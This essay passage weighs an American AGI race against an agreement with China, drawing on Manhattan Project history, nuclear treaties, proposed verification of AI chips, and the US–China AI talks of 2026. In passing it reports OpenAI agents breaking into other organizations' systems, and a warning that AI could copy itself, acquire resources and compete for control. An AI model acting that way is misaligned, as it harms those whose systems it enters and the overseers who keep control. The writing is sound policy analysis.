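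Stalin's response to the Manhattan Project may be the closest precedent. He learned about the project from spies during the war, and two weeks after Hiroshima he put his secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a top-priority program to build a Soviet bomb. China would have a harder time catching up if American companies kept their advantage in chips, but it already has several companies that want to build AGI. An American crash program might persuade the Chinese government to merge them and give them whatever chips it could find. That seems more likely than an attack on the United States, though an attack would be far worse. An advocate of racing has to count both as risks of starting the program.

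## Does the nuclear record support agreement instead of a race?

Some of the scientists who built the atomic bomb predicted the arms race before the first test and proposed ways to prevent it. Safety advocates often cite these scientists. The proposals failed, but from 1963 the nuclear powers agreed to limit tests, the spread of weapons and some of their own missiles. This history is the best evidence on the last premise of the race argument, that no agreement can replace winning.

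### The scientists who objected

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr thought an agreement should come before anyone had a bomb. In 1944 he urged Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to tell Stalin about the project and propose international control. That September the two leaders agreed to keep the project secret and have Bohr watched. Stalin already knew about it from his spies, so their secrecy mostly gave him another reason to distrust his allies.

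Joseph Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos in late 1944 had no effect at the time either. He had joined because he feared a German bomb, and he asked to leave when he heard that Germany had given up on building one. Forty years later he wrote that he had also been shocked to hear Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. Security officers suspected Rotblat of planning to spy for the Soviets, and he had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He thought most of them stayed because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work, and that they put off arguing about its use until after the test.

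In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the German refugee James Franck, sent the government a report on the bomb's likely consequences. They estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and that without an agreement a nuclear arms race would begin by "the morning after our first demonstration". They wanted the United States to show the bomb to other countries in a desert or on a barren island, because a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust an agreement needed. They also suggested rationing uranium ore and tracking its use. The government asked four physicists, including Oppenheimer, Fermi and Compton, about a demonstration, and they replied that they could propose none likely to end the war.

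Szilard's petition in July had 70 signatures. Groves held it back until August, and Truman never saw it. The Chicago scientists were more divided than the petition suggests. In a poll of 150 of them that month, 46 percent wanted to use the bomb on Japan in a limited way and then offer another chance to surrender. Only 26 percent preferred a demonstration in the United States.

The Franck committee's forecast was accurate, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later. But its members worked in secret for an employer that didn't need their consent. Scientists had more influence after the war, when they could speak openly and helped defeat a bill that would have given the military a large role in running atomic energy. AI researchers are closer to the position of those postwar scientists. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 over AI that improves itself, according to Mint (2026),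 and his reasons made the news. A secret AGI project would take away researchers' freedom to speak openly.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States did propose international control. In March 1946 the State Department published the Acheson–Lilienthal report, named for the diplomat Dean Acheson and the public power executive David Lilienthal. Oppenheimer supplied much of its technical argument. Lilienthal's panel doubted that inspectors could police national atomic programs, because a uranium mine looks the same whether the uranium is meant for electricity or bombs.

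The panel proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every enrichment plant and large reactor. Countries could do only safer work, such as medical research, on their own. If inspectors found a government enriching uranium, they would know it had broken the rules, whatever its explanation. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that no government would get far ahead of the others by seizing the plants on its territory.

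Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a version of this to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added guaranteed punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that the United States disarm first. It would destroy its bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, and governments would work out controls separately.

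Less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. On December 25 the first Soviet reactor started up in Moscow. On December 30 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not proceed without Soviet consent.

Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied this period for lessons about other powerful technologies in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). They found that radical schemes can gain wide support when a technology is very dangerous, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". Some American officials expected the Soviet Union to refuse and valued the plan mainly because the refusal would make Moscow look bad. Zaidi and Dafoe also think secrecy may have done harm and that policymakers mostly acted without a clear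 strategy.

Groves's case shows how secrecy could distort a decision. He had quietly bought up most of the known supply of high-grade uranium ore and expected the Soviet Union to need as long as 20 years to build a bomb. An official who believed him had little reason to make concessions. The Soviets then found enough uranium of their own. Chip export controls could similarly fail to secure a long lead.

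Stalin seems unlikely to have accepted the Baruch Plan even if the United States had dropped its ban on vetoing penalties or stopped making bombs during the talks, though some safety advocates see the plan as a missed chance. He had ordered his own crash program ten months before Baruch spoke, and inspectors traveling around the Soviet Union would have revealed targets for American bombers. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is a general problem, because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating often reveal enough to help an attacker. Bohr's plan to approach Stalin before the first test is harder to judge, since nobody tried it.

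People who favor racing take the Baruch Plan's failure as proof that a rival won't accept control of a weapon it doesn't yet have. They are probably right about 1946. But the failure also counts against the deals that several of them propose. Aschenbrenner would approach China once the United States was clearly winning, and Amodei's coalition would share benefits with countries that joined it. Baruch also offered to share benefits, when the United States had a total monopoly, and the Soviet Union built a bomb instead. Aschenbrenner could answer that superintelligence would let the United States enforce its terms, which its few unassembled bombs in 1946 did not. But the offer would then be an ultimatum, and China would have good reason to act before the United States could deliver it.

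An agreement between the United States and China not to build superintelligence would resemble Bohr's proposal more than Baruch's, because both countries would be giving up something neither has yet. They wouldn't start out equal, though, because the United States has much more computing power, and China could see a freeze as a way to make that advantage permanent.

### What later treaties achieved

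After the Baruch Plan failed, the United States and the Soviet Union took 17 years to agree on a major nuclear treaty, and did so only after the Cuban missile crisis. The agreements that followed depended heavily on what each side could verify for itself.

| Treaty | What it limited | How parties could check | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Tests in the air, underwater and in space | Seismographs, air samples, satellites | Underground tests |
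| Nonproliferation Treaty, 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons | Inspectors who account for nuclear material | Fixed limits on the five recognized nuclear powers |
| ABM Treaty and SALT I, 1972 | Missile defenses and missile launchers | Satellites | The number of warheads on each missile |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | No inspections | Any way to catch a cheater |
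| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched medium-range missiles | Satellites and inspectors on site | Missiles on ships and aircraft |

The test ban leaves out underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. The United States wanted seven a year, and the Soviet Union would accept three. Both countries moved their tests underground, and most of the world's nuclear tests took place after the ban. The Nonproliferation Treaty was more successful. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and nine have it today. American alliances and pressure are part of the reason the number stayed low.

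The ABM Treaty is the most encouraging precedent for an agreement on AGI. A defense that could stop every incoming missile would have let its owner attack without fear of retaliation, which is the kind of advantage people now expect from superintelligence. The United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to build almost no missile defenses. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the treaty, and the Soviet government admitted the violation six years later. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew. But many experts doubted that missile defenses would work, so giving them up was a smaller sacrifice than giving up AGI would be.

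The biological weapons treaty is the most worrying precedent. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons program, employing tens of thousands of people. Biological weapons research can be done in ordinary buildings with the same equipment as medical research. Much AI research can likewise be done in ordinary buildings with equipment that has civilian uses.

China's record supports people who expect it to refuse limits while it is behind. It denounced the test ban, tested its first bomb the following year, and joined the Nonproliferation Treaty only in 1992, when it had a secure place among the nuclear powers. It takes a similar position now. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, but Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) argues that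 China's arsenal is so much smaller than the American and Russian arsenals that three-way negotiations would be unfair and unrealistic.

Countries have sometimes given up on a weapon before building it. Sweden had a serious nuclear weapons program in the 1950s and abandoned it in the 1960s. But Sweden wasn't competing with a nuclear power for world leadership, so its decision is weak evidence of what China would do.

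### What inspectors could check

Nuclear inspectors mostly count material. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for one. Enriching uranium takes special plants, and plutonium can't be copied like a computer file.

Advanced AI chips are the nearest equivalent. A few companies make them, using machines from a single Dutch supplier, so inspectors could in principle track each chip from the factory. But there are millions of chips, most do ordinary commercial work, and smugglers already move some across borders. A finished AI model is harder to track, because anyone with access can copy its weights.

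Satellites can spot large data centers, as they can large reactors. But inspectors can also learn a lot from a reactor's fuel, and a data center leaves no such physical record of its work. A training run gives off only heat, with nothing comparable to the seismic waves from an underground nuclear test, which seismographs can detect thousands of miles away.

Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic. They argue that a superintelligence project would be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to tell apart from civilian AI, as in past cases where verification worked. That might be true of a secret military project, but not of the companies now closest to superintelligence, which train frontier models on the same kinds of chips that serve their customers and are a large part of the American economy.

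*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, proposes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. The layers are meant to overlap, so that a cheater who defeated one would still have to get past the others.

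In a typical scheme, a monitoring device would record a coded fingerprint of what a group of chips is doing at regular intervals. The owner would declare what the work was and keep the files. Inspectors would then choose some intervals at random, repeat the calculations on computers that both sides trust, and check that the fingerprints match. If an owner lied about 5 percent of the intervals, one random check would have a 5 percent chance of catching it, and sixty would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). The inspectors would not need to take the model away.

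This works only for chips that inspectors know about. The table shows how large a hidden cluster would have to be to finish a training run in 100 days, using H100 chips at 40 percent of their theoretical speed.

| Training run | Operations | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in MIRI's proposed treaty | 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5,800 | 7 megawatts |
| Largest run by mid-2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 116,000 | 146 megawatts |

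The last of these would use as much electricity as about 120,000 American homes and would be hard to hide for long. The others could fit in buildings that nobody would notice. So inspectors have a much better chance of stopping a country from moving ahead of the frontier than of stopping it from secretly repeating what others did a few years ago.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI tries to close this gap by proposing very low limits. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of what it took to train GPT-4. The coalition would also monitor any cluster with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the training limit.

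Better algorithms would erode it faster than that. If they improve by half an order of magnitude a year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, then after two years a training run needs only a tenth of the compute to achieve the same result. MIRI would therefore also ban research that makes training more efficient. This is probably the weakest part of the plan, because inspectors can count chips but have no comparable way to find a new idea.

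Automated AI research creates a newer problem for inspectors. Most proposals focus on training runs, but an AI would design its successor after its own training, and it may do so in the same data centers that run a commercial coding assistant. To tell the two apart, an inspector would have to know what each was working on. Companies and governments would resist that much access, since it would also expose customers' secrets.

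Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the devices they describe don't exist yet or haven't been tested against serious attempts to defeat them. MIRI admits that the political will for its treaty doesn't exist either.

Even with perfect inspections, a country could throw the inspectors out and use its data centers to start a banned training run the same day. If the United States had 16 times as much computing power as China and both broke an agreement at once, a run that took the United States 100 days would take China more than four years. The Acheson–Lilienthal panel wanted to spread atomic plants around the world to avoid this kind of imbalance. An AI agreement that China would sign might have to do something similar with chips, perhaps by requiring the United States to shut some down or let China have more. American politicians would find either very hard to accept.

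None of this rules out a useful agreement, because imperfect checks could still be enough if the two countries are in a trust dilemma.

### A Manhattan Project for AI safety

People who want more caution have also invoked the Manhattan Project. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, called for a "Manhattan Project for AI safety" in *Politico* in May 2023. He wanted the leading AI companies to tell the government their plans in confidence, work together on safety, and train and test risky models in government data centers with no connection to the internet. The project would also give outside scientists models to study and provide computing for the government's own AI.

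The Manhattan Project comparison fits Hammond's organizational ideas fairly well. Groves brought rival institutions together on secured sites and spent whatever the work needed. Competing companies may need a similar push to share safety research, which is a good reason for government involvement even if a government wouldn't build AGI any faster.

A Manhattan Project suits safety research less well than it suited building a bomb. Researchers could test a bomb by detonating it, but no single test would show that they had made superintelligence safe. Safety research also benefits from outsiders who look for mistakes, and Groves tried to keep outsiders away. The larger danger is that the project could change its purpose. It would have some of the world's most secure computers and the best researchers, so a later president who wanted to race would already have most of what a race requires. Los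 Alamos continued after Germany's defeat and the end of the war, and went on to work on hydrogen bombs.

Others want one project for the whole world. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI while everyone else observed a moratorium. The Manhattan Project was itself international. British scientists, including Rotblat, worked at Los Alamos under an agreement that Roosevelt and Churchill signed in 1943. In 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off, and Britain built its own bomb by 1952. Since that partnership did not last long after the war, one between the United States and China would need much firmer guarantees.

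The Acheson–Lilienthal authority is a better model for an AGI consortium, because it too would have put the dangerous work under joint ownership and banned it everywhere else. Scattering the authority's plants could have limited the damage from a seizure, but scattering facilities wouldn't help against a consortium member that stole a superintelligence's weights. The consortium would also have to admit scientists from countries that spy on each other.

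### Where the American and Chinese talks stand

Actual diplomacy is much more modest. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start government talks on AI, the first under the Trump administration, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Negotiators held the AI talks in September, alongside trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the AI talks "candid, in-depth and constructive". At a summit in Washington a few days later, the two presidents agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue the dialogue in November.

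The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the two sides' official statements describe similar results, but the White House writes "super intelligence" wherever the Chinese foreign ministry writes "AI". The White House also says the leaders agreed to use the American term. China still calls the talks the China-US AI Dialogue.

A hotline could be useful after a summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into other organizations' systems. If an AI agent got into sensitive Chinese infrastructure, Washington would need a way to persuade Beijing that it hadn't ordered an attack. One investor quoted by The Straits Times asked what would count as an "incident" and who would answer the call. The nuclear precedent is mildly encouraging, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and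 signed the test ban that August. But they had already been negotiating about tests for years, and there is no comparable draft treaty on AI ready to sign.

On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the next round to include exchanges on how to test advanced models before release. In September, Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). On November 19, hours before he met Xi at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*).

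The next day, back at the White House, Trump said of superintelligence that "it may be too super" and announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he did not say what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them. At the same press conference he said, "Whoever wins SI wins."

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi both want a human involved in any major military operation. He added that this had nothing to do with competition and that American companies needed to keep their lead.

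China's account is vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carries a state news agency report that Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the foreign ministry's record doesn't mention limits on military systems, and that Xi agreed with President Biden in 2024 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers many more operations, but according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether the presidents made a new commitment or repeated a principle they both already favored.

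Chinese officials have been more explicit about loss of control in documents for domestic readers. In 2025 China's internet regulator warned that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. After the Hugging Face attack, a July 2026 commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, said that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk, and blamed American policy for paying too little attention to safety.

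The journal went further on November 16 with an article that, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. The Chinese phrase translated as "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "intelligence burst". The article doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view instead of a change in policy.

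These statements weaken the claim that nobody in Beijing would understand what an agreement was for, but they don't show that China would accept a limit. Mint reports that some engineers at Chinese companies consider an existential threat distant, and that Zhipu, also called Z.AI, plans to spend two years on AI that can improve itself. Its co-founder promised billions of dollars for safety research as part of the same effort. Amodei says much the same about his own company's work, so American readers shouldn't be surprised to find both ambition and worry in China.

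Chinese experts repeated the position in December at a forum in Hong Kong, after new essays by Amodei and Altman urging caution. Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, said development matters above all. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that he would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese AI strategy institute, suggested safety standards and mandatory incident reports like those in civil aviation. The forum's moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, thought AI had already begun to improve itself.

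Gao's exception could be large, since a system that can change its own goals is what safety advocates most want to prevent. Gong's incident reports are also close to what the two governments have already agreed to discuss. So an agreement on testing and reporting looks possible without either country agreeing to slow down. But Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

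American export controls on chips will complicate even the smaller deal. Three days before the November meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in data centers abroad, and China objected. Xi has said that countries shouldn't put their own security above that of others, which Mint interprets as a criticism of the controls. American officials regard the controls as the source of their lead, so China would probably ask the United States to ease them before anything else in return for accepting inspections.

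The two governments also need people who can do the technical work between summits. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds, the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process". The United States created a permanent arms control agency in 1961, two years before the test ban. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
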